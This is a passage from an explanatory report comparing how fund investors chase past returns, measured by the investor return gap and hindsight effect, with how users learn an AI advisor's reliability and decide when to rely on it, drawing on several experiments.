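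These explanations can all be partly true. The experiment had no skilled managers and no changes of strategy, so rational learning about either can't explain what its participants did. In real markets, some of the response to returns is probably justified, but flow data alone can't show how much.

### Do good returns continue?

Above-average fund returns mostly do not persist. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues cite research finding that a manager who beat the average one year was less likely than not to beat it the next. According to Roussanov and colleagues, most studies find that consistent underperformance is far more common than consistent outperformance. High fees are one reason, since a fund charges them every year regardless of its returns.

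If investors respond as Sirri and Tufano found, they react most strongly to the records of top-ranked funds, which predict little about future returns, and least to those of bottom-ranked funds, which predict more. An investor who only avoided expensive funds with long records of poor returns would use the evidence better.

Sirri and Tufano, however, cite a 1996 study by the economist Martin Gruber in which funds receiving new money went on to beat index funds, even after fees and an adjustment for risk. The top tenth of funds identified by Roussanov and colleagues could also outperform, but their method combined each fund's whole history with its fees and a statistical prior, which is much more careful than picking last year's winner. A track record may therefore contain useful information that a one-year ranking misses.

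### What carries over to AI advisors

The largest difference between funds and AI advisors is capacity. An AI that correctly identifies one person's rash does not become less accurate because a million others ask about theirs. Heavy demand may slow the service or raise its price, but it usually does not make the answers worse. Without that decline in quality, the process that erases a winning fund's advantage in Berk and Green's model does not occur.

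Following the better record can help AI users where it would not help fund investors. If one advisor is right 90% of the time and another 80%, everyone who moves to the better one gains 10 percentage points of accuracy, however many people move. As in the previous section, users have to judge whether the record is long and recent enough to show which advisor is better. With funds, even investors who identify the best manager may gain nothing, because others have identified the same manager and already put their money in. A rush of users towards a successful AI is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than a rush of money into a successful fund.

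Lynch and Musto argue that bad returns predict a fund's future less well than good returns, because fund companies usually keep strategies that work and replace those that don't. The same reasoning applies to AI advisors, except that AI companies also replace models that are doing well, so an AI's good record can go out of date as quickly as a bad one.

Markets are the exception to the rule about capacity. If an AI correctly values a share at $52 when it is trading at $50, the first users to buy make about $2 a share. But if the AI's past successes have attracted thousands of users who all receive the same tip, their purchases push the price to $52 within moments, and those who buy last gain nothing, even though the valuation was just as accurate for them. A user therefore can't tell from the AI's record of accuracy alone whether following such advice will be profitable, because that also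 depends on how many other people are acting on it.

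## The gap between what funds earn and what their investors earn

Investors add money to funds that have recently done well. Researchers usually measure what this costs investors by comparing the return a fund reports with the return on the money they had in it.

Suppose a fund gains 30% in one year and loses 10% in the next. A dollar left in the fund for both years becomes 1.3 × 0.9 = $1.17, a gain of 8.2% a year. That 8.2% is the time-weighted return, the figure that funds normally report. It doesn't depend on how much money investors had in the fund or when they added it.

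Now suppose an investor puts in $100 at the start and, pleased with the first year, adds another $100 at the end of it. The investor has $230 in the fund when it loses 10%, and finishes with $207. The dollar-weighted return is the constant yearly return, r, at which those two deposits would have grown to the same final sum:

100 × (1 + r)² + 100 × (1 + r) = 207

Solving this gives 2.3% a year. The investor return gap is the fund's return minus the investor's, in this case 5.9 percentage points.

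The dollar-weighted return is also an average of the yearly returns, weighted toward years when investors had more money in the fund. Here the good year gets a weight of 31% and the bad year 69%, in proportion to the present value of the money in the fund at the start of each year. The fund's reported return weights the two years about equally.

### Morningstar's estimate

The investment research company Morningstar estimates this gap every year for US mutual funds and exchange-traded funds (ETFs). *Mind the Gap 2026* (Ptak, 2026) estimates that the average dollar in these funds earned 8.7% a year in the ten years to the end of 2025, while the funds earned 9.9%. The gap was 1.2 percentage points a year, or about 12% of the funds' return.

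Ptak treated nearly 23,000 funds as one pool and added up their assets and flows for each month. The investors' return is the constant rate at which the pool's starting assets and monthly flows would produce its final assets. The funds' return is the rate at which the starting assets would have grown if nobody had added or withdrawn money. Funds that closed during the decade stay in the pool as if their investors had held cash from then on, but the pool excludes funds launched after 2015. The result is weighted by dollars, so wealthy investors count for more.

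| Type of fund | Investors' return (% a year) | Funds' return (% a year) | Gap (points, before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock | 12.8 | 13.3 | 0.4 |
| Allocation (a mix of stocks and bonds) | 7.8 | 8.4 | 0.7 |
| Taxable bond | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| International stock | 7.8 | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| Municipal bond | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Single-sector stock | 9.4 | 10.6 | 1.2 |
| Alternative | 2.6 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
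| All funds | 8.7 | 9.9 | 1.2 |

The overall gap is wider than the gap in most of the groups. Weighted by starting assets, the groups' gaps average only about 0.8 points, and much of the rest of the overall gap probably comes from money moving between groups. Over the decade, investors withdrew a net $1.6 trillion from US stock funds and put $1.5 trillion into taxable bond funds, which earned far less. Some may have become afraid to hold stocks. Others may have been close to retirement, or selling stocks that had risen to keep the same mix of stocks and bonds.

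The gap also varied with how investors could trade and how volatile the funds were. It was 1.6 points for ETFs and 1.2 for ordinary mutual funds. Among all funds, the least volatile fifth had a gap of 0.4 points and the most volatile fifth had a gap of 2.1. Ptak takes this as a sign that large swings tempt people to trade at bad moments. The gap varied little with fees, from 1.0 points among the cheapest funds to 1.2 among the most expensive. Morningstar (2026) attributes the small gap for allocation funds partly to retirement plans, in which people automatically buy the same fund every payday.

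Ptak also expresses the shortfall in dollars, as about $3.8 trillion of "timing-related effects". That figure is easy to misread because it includes gains that investors missed by withdrawing money to spend. If someone withdrew $100 at the start of the decade to help pay for a car, the shortfall includes the $157 that the money would have earned at 9.9% a year.

Ptak warns against treating the results as evidence of "dumb money". Sensible habits such as investing part of every paycheck can create a gap. Someone who buys a fund after it has risen hasn't lost the earlier gains, because their money wasn't in the fund yet. Mistimed trades can't hurt everyone at once, since every sale has a buyer, although the buyers may be outside the funds in the study.

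Morningstar has not always been so careful. Its *Mind the Gap 2024* (2024) was subtitled "Investors lost out on about 15% of the return their funds generated." The 2026 study still suggests investing fixed sums on a regular schedule to narrow the gap, although *Mind the Gap 2023* (2023) reported no evidence that this would have significantly improved investors' dollar-weighted returns.

### The bitcoin funds

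The widest gap that Ptak reports for a whole class of funds comes from a separate case study of the first US bitcoin ETFs, which opened in January 2024. By the end of 2025, the average dollar in them had gained about 22% a year, nearly 14 points less than the funds. The price of bitcoin then fell, and by the end of June 2026 the average dollar had lost 5.8% a year since the launch, while the funds had gained 8.5% a year, a gap of just over 14 points.

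Investors put in the most money in early 2024 and the first half of 2025, after the price had risen sharply, and withdrew money when it later fell. This looks like performance chasing, and by June 2026 it had worked out badly. But the gap was almost the same size six months earlier, when the average dollar invested had earned much more than it would have in a savings account. The gap is therefore a poor guide to whether buying left people better or worse off.

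The gap can mislead about single funds as well. Investors withdrew money from the Grayscale Bitcoin Trust soon after the launch, before bitcoin fell, so that fund's investors appear to have timed their trades well. Ptak thinks at least some of the money went into the other new bitcoin funds, in which case its owners still faced the same fall.

### The hindsight effect

Suppose the invented fund instead gained 8% in its second year, after the same 30% gain in its first. Investors can ordinarily expect 8% a year from a fund of this kind. The fund would then earn 18.5% a year, while the investor who added $100 after the first year would earn 15.3%, just over 3 points less.

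This investor did nothing wrong. The second $100 earned an ordinary return, and no decision at the end of the first year could have put it in the fund earlier. The deposit gave the second year a weight of about two thirds in the investor's average, so the excellent first year counted for less.

The same deposit would have made the investor look skillful if the first year had been bad. If the fund loses 10% and then gains 8%, it loses 1.4% a year, but the investor who adds $100 in between gains 1.7% a year. Someone who adds $100 whatever happens will sometimes beat the fund and sometimes trail it, and the differences roughly cancel. A performance chaser adds money only after good years, and so only trails the fund. Withdrawing after a bad year has a similar effect. An investor who starts with $200, loses 10%, takes out $100 and earns 8% on the rest has a return of −4.7% a year, against −1.4%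 for the fund.

Hayley (2014), in *Hindsight Effects in Dollar-Weighted Returns*, used the term "hindsight effect" for the part of the investor return gap that arises because money follows past returns, even when later returns are no worse than usual. Adding money after unusually good returns changes the weights in the calculation but not investors' expected final wealth, whereas adding it before unusually poor returns leaves them poorer.

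Hayley compares the effect to quitting while ahead. Suppose people toss a fair coin up to twice, hoping for heads, but stop if the first toss is heads. Half finish with a success rate of 100%, a quarter with 50% and a quarter with 0%. The average success rate is 62.5%, although nobody can influence the coin. Fund investors who chase returns do the reverse. They invest more after a success, which makes their results look worse than their prospects were.

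A later paper gives a rough formula for the size of the effect. Hayley (2018), in *Further Biases in Using Dollar-Weighted Returns to Infer Investment Timing Effects*, assumed that returns are unrelated from one period to the next and that money arrives in proportion to how far the latest return was above average. Over a long period the expected gap is then about

gap ≈ w × σ² / 2

Here σ is the standard deviation of the fund's returns and w measures how strongly investors respond to them. If w is 0.5, a return 10 points above average brings in new money worth 5% of the fund. The gap is then about 1 point a year for a fund whose yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20%, and about a quarter of a point for one at 10%. Nobody in the model can predict the next return, so the gap doesn't come from bad timing.

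Volatile funds should therefore have wider gaps even if their investors behave like other investors. A good year in a volatile fund is further above average, so it draws in more money, and the new money misses a larger gain. This offers another explanation for the pattern that Ptak attributes to temptation.

### How much of the gap is bad timing?

Hayley also proposed a way to split the gap into a hindsight effect and a timing effect. The calculation starts from an imaginary history in which every month has the same average return and no money moves. It then replaces the imaginary figures with the real ones in order (the first month's return, the first month's flow, the second month's return, and so on) and recalculates the dollar-weighted return after each step. When it enters a real flow, all later returns are still at the average, so any change must come from how the flow relates to past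 returns. These changes add up to the hindsight effect, and the changes from entering real returns add up to the timing effect.

US stocks in 1929 illustrate the difference between the hindsight effect and the timing effect. Investors that year added money worth 9.4% of what they already held. Including this inflow in the calculation lowered the dollar-weighted return by 0.06 percentage points through the hindsight effect, because the strong returns of the late 1920s then counted for less. The new money's losses in the crash of the following years are part of the timing effect.

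For stocks on two US exchanges from 1926 to 2002, the market returned 9.9% a year, while the average dollar invested earned 8.6%. Earlier work had attributed the whole gap of 1.3 points to bad timing. Hayley attributed about 0.2 points to timing and 0.95 to hindsight, with a small remainder from converting monthly figures to yearly ones. The total gap also depends on the period and the data. Keswani and Stolin, in *Dollar-weighted returns to stock investors*, found that investors did better than the market in the last two thirds of that period. They also found that UK investors trailed the market by 1.1 points in one database but beat it by 1.3 points in a more complete one.

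The most direct challenge to Morningstar's figures is *Bad Timing Does Not Cost Investors 15% of Their Funds' Returns* (Fulkerson, Jordan and colleagues, 2026). Morningstar's 2025 study had found a gap of 1.2 percentage points a year for 2015 to 2024. Using the same sample, Fulkerson and colleagues estimate that poor timing cost investors only 0.10 points a year. Over ten years, a $10,000 investment in funds earning 9% a year would end up about $200 short at 0.10 points a year and about $2,500 short at 1.2 points.

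Riley (2026), one of the paper's four authors, explains the result with a thought experiment in a summary titled *Do Investors Really Lose 15% of Fund Returns to Bad Timing?* If all fund returns were random, people who chased past returns would tend to show a large gap, but chasing would neither help nor hurt them, because their wealth would depend only on future returns. Riley adds that the estimate applies to investors as a whole, so some people, and the investors in some funds, may still lose a lot by trading at bad times. The researchers also did not find that investors gain significantly from their timing.

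An earlier draft of the paper covered 2013 to 2022, a period for which Morningstar had reported a gap of 1.7 points. According to CXO Advisory's *Don't Mind the Gap?*, the draft put the cost of timing at 0.03 points and the recalculated gap at 0.08. If so, other changes to the calculation must explain more of the difference from Morningstar's figure than the hindsight effect does. But both versions of the paper put the cost of timing close to zero.

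Ptak's study appeared in August 2026, three months after the published paper, and does not mention that paper or the hindsight effect. Ptak makes much the same point in cautioning about money that arrives after a rise, but doesn't estimate how much of the 1.2 points is harmless.

### Objections to the split

Johnston, Hatem and Paul (2015), in *Aggregation and Dollar-Weighted Returns Issues*, call Hayley's method of splitting the gap flawed. They argue that the gap for whole stock markets depends mainly on how large the final balance is compared with the first one. Their objection does little to support the claim that investors time their trades badly, because a gap that mostly reflects how much a market has grown isn't evidence of bad timing.

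The method also requires an assumed average return, and the result depends on the one chosen. For the 1926 to 2002 data, Hayley's estimate of the hindsight effect was 0.67 points with an assumed average of 8% a year and 1.09 points with 11%. The effect was a large part of the gap at any plausible average return, but the estimate's second decimal place is not very reliable.

Treating the fund's own average over the period as its normal return introduces an error. The invented fund that gained 30% and then 8% averaged 18.5% a year. Treating 18.5% as normal makes the second year look poor, so the method labels about half of the investor's gap as bad timing. With 8% as normal, it attributes the whole gap to hindsight. Longer records don't remove the error. In Hayley's later paper, about a third of the gap appears to be bad timing even when returns are completely random.

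Hayley discusses an analysis of US stock funds from 1990 to 2016 that used each fund's own average and attributed 0.71 points of a 1.80-point gap to bad timing. The error from that method alone would produce about a third of the gap, or 0.60 points, which is most of the estimate. The error makes investors look worse, so if it also affects the estimate by Fulkerson and colleagues, the true cost of timing is even lower than 0.10 points.

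On present evidence, the average dollar in US funds loses little to bad timing, even though investors clearly chase returns. This fits the finding that above-average returns mostly don't persist. Someone who moves from one ordinary fund to another because of last year's results should expect ordinary returns either way, apart from any difference in fees and taxes.

### Usage-weighted accuracy

The fund researchers did not apply their measure to AI, but it is easy to adapt. The counterpart of a fund's reported return is the AI advisor's average accuracy over several periods. The counterpart of the investors' return is its usage-weighted accuracy, in which periods of heavy use count for more. The difference between them is

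usage-weighted accuracy − average accuracy = Cov(use, accuracy) / average use

Cov is the covariance. To calculate it, take each period's use minus average use, multiply by that period's accuracy minus average accuracy, and average the results. It is negative when people use the AI most in the periods when it does worst. (The sign is the opposite of the investor return gap, where a positive number means that investors earned less.)

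Suppose an AI answers 90% of questions correctly in its first month and 80% in its second. An office asks it 100 questions in the first month and, impressed by the results, 300 in the second. The AI's average monthly accuracy is 85%. The covariance between use and accuracy is the average of −100 × 5 and 100 × −5, which is −500. Dividing by the average use of 200 questions gives −2.5 percentage points, so the office's usage-weighted accuracy is 82.5%.

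The office may still have benefited from asking more questions. If its staff would otherwise have answered the extra 200 and got 65% right, sending them to the AI, which got 80% right, produced about 30 more correct answers. The figure is negative only because the AI did even better in the first month, which is another example of the hindsight effect.

Averaging individual users' success rates can mislead in the same way as the coin game. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and each user plans to ask it two questions but stops if the first answer is wrong. Then 64% of users see two right answers, 16% see a right one followed by a wrong one, and 20% see only a wrong one. Their individual success rates average 72%, while counting every answer equally gives the correct 80%.

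### What the user switches to

Usage-weighted accuracy can also miss a real loss completely. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, with errors that come at random, and a user working alone is right 65% of the time. After each error, the user stops using the AI for five tasks and then returns. The AI would have been just as accurate on those tasks as on the ones it handled, so over a long run its usage-weighted accuracy equals its average accuracy. The measure borrowed from funds therefore shows no loss from timing, even though the user is 15 percentage points less accurate on the tasks done alone.

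But an AI that errs on one task in five handles five tasks, on average, up to and including its next error. The user then does five alone. The AI therefore does half of all tasks at 80% accuracy and the user does the other half at 65%, for an overall accuracy of 72.5%. Following the AI every time would have given 80%, so the habit lowers accuracy by 7.5 percentage points.

The general rule for this kind of switching is

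loss = share of tasks done without the AI × (AI's accuracy − accuracy of the alternative)

If the user switched to a second AI that was also right 80% of the time, the loss would be zero, apart from the trouble of switching. If the second AI were right 75% of the time, the loss would be 2.5 points. A specialist who is right 90% of the time alone does better whenever they stop using the first AI, so their mistake is returning to it.

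A more accurate advisor doesn't necessarily reduce the loss from this habit by much. An AI that is right 95% of the time makes an error once in 20 tasks, so the same user would abandon it for 5 tasks in every 25. The user loses 30 points of accuracy on each of those tasks instead of 15, so the overall loss is 6 points, compared with 7.5 for the weaker AI.

An investor who leaves one stock fund for another with similar prospects loses little, but one who leaves for cash gives up whatever stocks earn above cash in the meantime. Clients who switch off an automated investment advisor face the same choice. For users of AI advisors, the equivalent of moving to cash is often relying on their own judgment. Measuring the loss therefore requires a record of how accurate people were on the tasks they did without the AI, which the AI's usage logs do not contain.

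## How people learn an AI's reliability when they see the outcomes

How often people abandon a good advisor depends on how far each new result moves their opinion of it. The simplest model of that process is the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong. The rate, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the latest outcome. If a user's estimate starts at 0.70 and the rate is 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.73 after a success and falls to 0.63 after an error. With a rate of 0.5, it rises to 0.85 or falls to 0.35.

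A high rate makes the order of the results matter. This table shows where a user who starts at 0.70 ends up after four successes and one error, with the Beta-Bernoulli benchmark for comparison:

| Order of outcomes | Delta rule, rate 0.1 | Delta rule, rate 0.5 | Beta-Bernoulli, S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error first, then four successes | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Four successes, then the error | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

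The last three outcomes carry 87.5% of the weight in the estimate at a learning rate of 0.5 and 27% at a rate of 0.1, however long the record is.

The Beta-Bernoulli formula is itself a delta rule, but its rate shrinks as evidence accumulates. The rate on the nth case is 1/(S + n), so with a prior strength of 10 it is 0.09 on the first case and less than 0.01 on the hundredth. If a user's rate stays constant and the AI is right 80% of the time, the user's estimate keeps fluctuating around 0.80, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points at a rate of 0.1 and 23 points at a rate of 0.5. At a rate of 0.5, a single error always takes the estimate to 0.5 or lower, so a user who is right 65% of the time without the AI would stop relying on it after every error.

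Some versions of the rule use different learning rates for successes and errors. If the rates are 0.1 for successes and 0.3 for errors, a user's estimate of an AI that is right 80% of the time would average only 0.57 in the long run. A user who is right 65% of the time without the AI would therefore often work alone, even after seeing thousands of outcomes.

Researchers have long modeled trust in automation as depending on earlier trust and recent events. In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray used a time-series model of this kind to describe operators' trust in a simulated industrial plant, with the plant's recent performance and faults as the events. Luke Strickland and colleagues later tested several learning models, including delta rules, against people's judgments of how reliable an automated system was.

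### Beliefs after each outcome

The experiment by Biswas and colleagues with the scripted AI measured people's beliefs after each outcome. Participants did the three tasks in random order, with ten questions in each. On each question, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer. Either way, they then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time. This meant that people who stopped using the AI kept learning about it, whereas outside a laboratory, users who drop an advisor usually stop seeing how well it performs.

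Participants' beliefs moved only about half as far as the benchmark prescribed, with estimates from 47% to 52% depending on how the researchers handled incoherent answers about priors. If the benchmark called for a fall from 70 to 64, the average participant's belief would have fallen to about 67. Performance chasers would have moved further than the benchmark, so this result suggests the opposite of performance chasing.

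Participants also carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. When a participant's belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was on average 3 points higher at the start of the next. The figure was 4.3 in a simpler analysis that did not allow for some people giving higher ratings in general. The AI's actual accuracy in the earlier task made no measurable difference beyond its effect on beliefs.

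Biswas and colleagues treat this as a bias, because a rational user would start fresh with each unrelated task. That standard seems too strict, because participants did not know the experimenters had set the three accuracies separately, and some carry-over is reasonable if an AI that is good at one thing tends to be good at others. Still, carry-over would have misled people here, since the AI was far worse at grammar than at pictures.

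People with higher opinions of the AI used it more. In the analysis that included both belief in the AI and self-confidence, a 10-point higher belief raised the odds of letting the AI answer by about 21%, while 10 points more self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. Someone who would otherwise let the AI answer half the time would do so 55% of the time in the first case and 46% in the second. The average change in belief after one error is perhaps 3 points, so it should hardly affect use. This is a rough inference, because the analysis compared different people as well as the same person at different times.

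Some differences between people existed before they saw any outcomes. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation initially gave the AI about 8 points more. Two users who see the same record and learn from it in the same way can therefore still rely on the AI to different degrees.

### Most reported beliefs did not move

An average response of one half could mean that everyone moved half as far as they should, or that half of the people moved the full distance and the rest didn't move. Biswas and colleagues reanalyzed the 7,200 reports and found that 67.3% had not changed since the previous outcome, and 76.4% had changed by less than 5 points.

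The slope of the reported changes against the benchmark was 0.49 overall, where 1 would mean that reports changed by exactly as much as the formula prescribes. Among the reports that changed, the slope was 0.95. Only a third of reports changed, but the overall slope was higher than a third, probably because reports changed most often after surprising outcomes, when the formula prescribes the largest changes.

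The 0.95 figure doesn't show that a third of people are good Bayesians. Biswas and colleagues selected those reports because they had moved, which excludes the smallest responses. The same person could also contribute both reports that moved and reports that didn't.

Participants may also change their beliefs without changing their reports. Suppose a participant rates the AI at 70, with a prior strength of 10, and then sees three successes. The formula raises the estimate to 73, then 75, then 77. If the participant answers only in multiples of ten, the report stays at 70 for a while and then jumps to 80, even though the latest success raised the estimate by only about 2 points. Other participants may have thought a small change wasn't worth moving the slider for, or grown tired of answering the same question 30 times.

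Rounding is a poor explanation for why some participants never changed their ratings through all 30 outcomes. Someone who started the grammar task at 70 and saw the AI get three of ten questions right should have ended near 50, a change too large to be lost in rounding. The participants whose ratings never changed had seen outcomes as surprising as everyone else's. By the end of a task, their ratings were off by about 30 points on average, compared with 21 for the rest. They may have learned nothing or stopped paying attention to the slider.

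People also showed some signs of ordinary learning. About 37% of reports changed after each of the first three outcomes in a task, compared with 29% to 33% later, which fits the idea that new evidence should count for less as a record grows. People also changed their reports slightly more often after errors than after equally surprising successes. They may react more strongly to errors, but those who already rate an AI near 100 also have little room to raise their rating.

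### Advice from an AI of unknown accuracy

In a larger experiment, even more beliefs stayed unchanged. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the way the AI arrived at its advice.) Participants estimated the chance that each person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their estimate. They never learned the true ages, so they could judge the AI only by comparing its verdicts with their own impressions.

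Participants left 78.6% of their estimates unchanged, and 32 of them never changed any. Some of this was harmless, since a person who is already sure that a face is over 21 has little reason to change their estimate when the AI agrees. But following the AI more often could have made participants more accurate. Their estimates fell on the right side of 50% for 62% of faces before the advice and 66% after it, while the AI was right 76% of the time.

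When people did change their estimates, they changed them most after the AI contradicted a confident judgment. Participants who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less, and then saw the AI disagree, raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 32%. When the AI contradicted a judgment closer to 50%, the average change was only 8 points. A user who applied Bayes' rule to the AI's true error rates, and assumed the AI's errors were unrelated to their own, would have gone from 2.5% to only about 7%. The larger shift may still have been wise. First impressions were right only 62% of the time, so many of the near-certain ones were probably overconfident.

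The experimenters told half of the participants how accurate the AI was, including how often it recognized people over and under 21, but both groups left 78.6% of their estimates unchanged. This was perhaps partly because both groups already had a fair idea of the AI's overall accuracy. The average guess was 68% in the informed group and 67% in the other.

Kovach and colleagues also checked whether people relied on the AI less after it seemed to make an obvious mistake. They looked for rounds in which a participant was at least 90% sure, the AI disagreed, and the participant changed their estimate by 5 points or less. The AI may have been right in some of these rounds. In the round that followed, participants revised their estimates 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in other rounds.

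Most of this apparent sharp loss of trust comes from how the researchers selected the rounds. A round qualified only if the participant barely revised their judgment, so people who rarely revise anything supplied many of the cases, and they rarely revised in the next round either. Once Kovach and colleagues accounted for differences between participants, the stage of the experiment and the current combination of judgment and advice, the drop shrank from 11 percentage points to 0.7, small enough to be chance. The average size of revisions did not fall significantly either, but movement toward the advice did, by 0.7 points. Comparing reliance before and after an error in real usage data could mislead in the same way if the people who encounter or notice errors differ from those who don't.

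### From one answer to other tasks

Users of a general-purpose AI also have to decide what its success on one question implies about the next. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such inferences for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets covering subjects such as mathematics, law and literature.

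For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer did not change people's expectations about the second. The researchers had to search for pairs where it did, but they could partly predict those pairs from the wording of the questions, so people seem to have consistent ideas about which abilities go together. They might take a good answer in college physics as a sign of skill in elementary mathematics, but not in Japanese literature. Biswas and colleagues found less selective carry-over between tasks, but their participants had seen ten outcomes from what was plainly the same assistant, rather than a single answer.

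Such inferences can make a more capable model perform worse in use. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that can both do arithmetic. One can do nothing else. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which most people would consider easier. If users give the first model only arithmetic, it is right every time. If they conclude that the second can do any mathematics, and give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it is right two thirds of the time. (They may still be better off with it, if they couldn't have done the multivariable problems themselves.)

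Vafa and colleagues used the survey answers to predict which questions people would hand over to a model. They found that larger models did better when mistakes mattered little. When mistakes mattered a lot, and people should hand over only questions they felt sure the model would answer correctly, the largest models could do worse because a short exchange made people too confident in them. The study tested models from 2024 and predicted people's choices rather than observing them, but newer models can also fail at tasks that look easier than those they have just done.

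Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, proposed that people make such errors because they assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI. They gave 414 mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5, which got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. Its success on a problem was unrelated to how many people could solve it. Participants predicting its answers still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, though the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's answers. They also lost more confidence in it after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and gained more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one.

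It was a mistake to treat this AI's failures on easy problems as a worse sign than its other failures. The same reasoning would be sound for a student, because someone who can't add probably can't do algebra.

The mistake can persist despite a lot of evidence. In a second experiment, 117 participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and saw whether their choice had succeeded. Half of the problems were easy for people, who solved 78% of them, and half were hard for people, who solved 23%. The AI solved 66% of each kind. Using humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones would give the best result, 72% correct answers. Using the AI for everything would give 66%, and using humans for everything about 51%.

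When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, and 55% found the best policy. When the experimenters presented it as a "black box", 15% ended up choosing it for everything, and 73% found the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that a humanlike presentation encourages people to judge AI by human standards. Limited feedback probably contributed to the mistakes in both groups, because participants saw only the results of the option they chose. Anyone who always gave the easy problems to the AI never learned that humans did better on them.

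The effect may extend to real products. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents useless answers from Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. Some of these errors were more understandable than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is understandable, while one about baby food is not. Among parents who saw the stranger errors, 39% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable ones. The strangeness of these errors was a poor guide to Dewey's quality, since most of its answers were very useful. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use the chatbot, or roughly 6 and 15 people, so the evidence about actual use is limited.

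People expect AI to resemble them in other ways too. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. Their predictions were much closer to other people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

However, a newer experiment found little sign that errors on easy tasks reduce reliance more than errors on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bид was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants who had seen errors on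 easy diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25, a difference that could be due to chance.

The design may explain why the result differs from that of Dreyfuss and Raux. Participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, from easiest to hardest or the reverse, which made it easy to notice where the AI failed. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an AI with odd weaknesses if they can tell what those weaknesses are. On a questionnaire, though, errors on easy diagrams did slightly more to lower participants' ratings of how useful they expected AI to be, so attitudes and reliance again gave different results.

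The bids also seem to have changed too little with the AI's record. For a person who cares only about average winnings, the AI is worth 45 cents at a success rate of 90% and 25 cents at 50%. A user with a prior strength of 10 would give the ten demonstrations half of the weight, so their bid should have been 10 cents lower after the worst record than after the best, but the actual difference was about 6 cents. However, bidders had to write the AI's instructions themselves, and doubts about their own skill could have made the AI's record matter less to them.

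### Chasing, sluggishness or a mixture of people

The evidence suggests that people differ in how they learn, rather than all chasing recent outcomes or all updating too slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared 13 models of how a participant's reports might develop over the ten outcomes of a task. A model in which the reports never change best described 36% of the 656 sequences they could classify. Delta rules came next, with the version that uses separate learning rates for good and bad news fitting 26% best and the single-rate version 4%. The standard Beta-Bernoulli formula was best for less than 1%.

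These labels are rough because ten outcomes are too few to distinguish the models reliably. The researchers' method correctly identified 60% of the data sets simulated from the no-change model and 40% of those simulated from the delta rule with two rates. But the no-change pattern tended to recur in the same people. The no-change model fit best in all three tasks for 18% of participants and in none of them for 52%. When it fit best in two of a participant's tasks, it also fit best in the remaining one 82% of the time, compared with 11% when it fit best in neither of the other two.

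Delta rules give the latest results the most weight, so people whose learning follows them are the most likely to chase performance. Whether they do depends on their learning rates. A low constant rate is close to correct over the first ten outcomes, as the benchmark's rate falls from 0.09 to 0.05 (for a prior strength of 10). It becomes a problem after hundreds of outcomes, and no participant in these experiments saw that many from an AI whose accuracy they could check.

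Even the finding that people update too little on average needs some care, because the benchmark took each participant's own prior as given, however weak. Someone who rates an AI at 70 with a prior strength of 2, and moves half as far as the formula requires, lowers the rating by about 12 points after one error. If the real differences between advisors justify a prior strength of 10, the rating should fall by only about 6 points. This person therefore reacts almost twice as strongly as they should, even though they underreact relative to their own prior.

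## What happens when users cannot tell whether the advice was right

Participants in the last section's experiments mostly saw the right answer soon after the advice. In everyday use, people often never see it, so they must decide how far to follow the next piece of advice without knowing how accurate the recent advice was.

### Why outcomes are often missing

Some outcomes come too late to learn from, as with advice about pensions or diet. Others have several possible causes. A job application might fail because of the AI's edits to the cover letter, the applicant's experience or a stronger rival. Questions about history or relationships may never have a settled answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, add that people mostly consult AI about things they don't already know, which makes its errors hard for them to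 notice.

A decision can also prevent users from learning whether the advice was right. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives the example of a college that never learns how a rejected student would have done. Suppose an AI recommends 20 of 100 applicants, the college admits only those, and 15 do well. The AI's visible record is 75% correct. If 40 of the 80 rejected applicants would have failed, the AI was right about only 55 of the 100, but the college cannot calculate that figure.

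Users can sometimes check an answer without waiting for an outcome. In *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (2023), people agreed with 89% of a question-answering system's correct answers and 61% of its wrong ones. When the researchers supplied the background information needed to judge the answers, people agreed with fewer wrong answers and about as many correct ones.

### Four experiments with and without feedback

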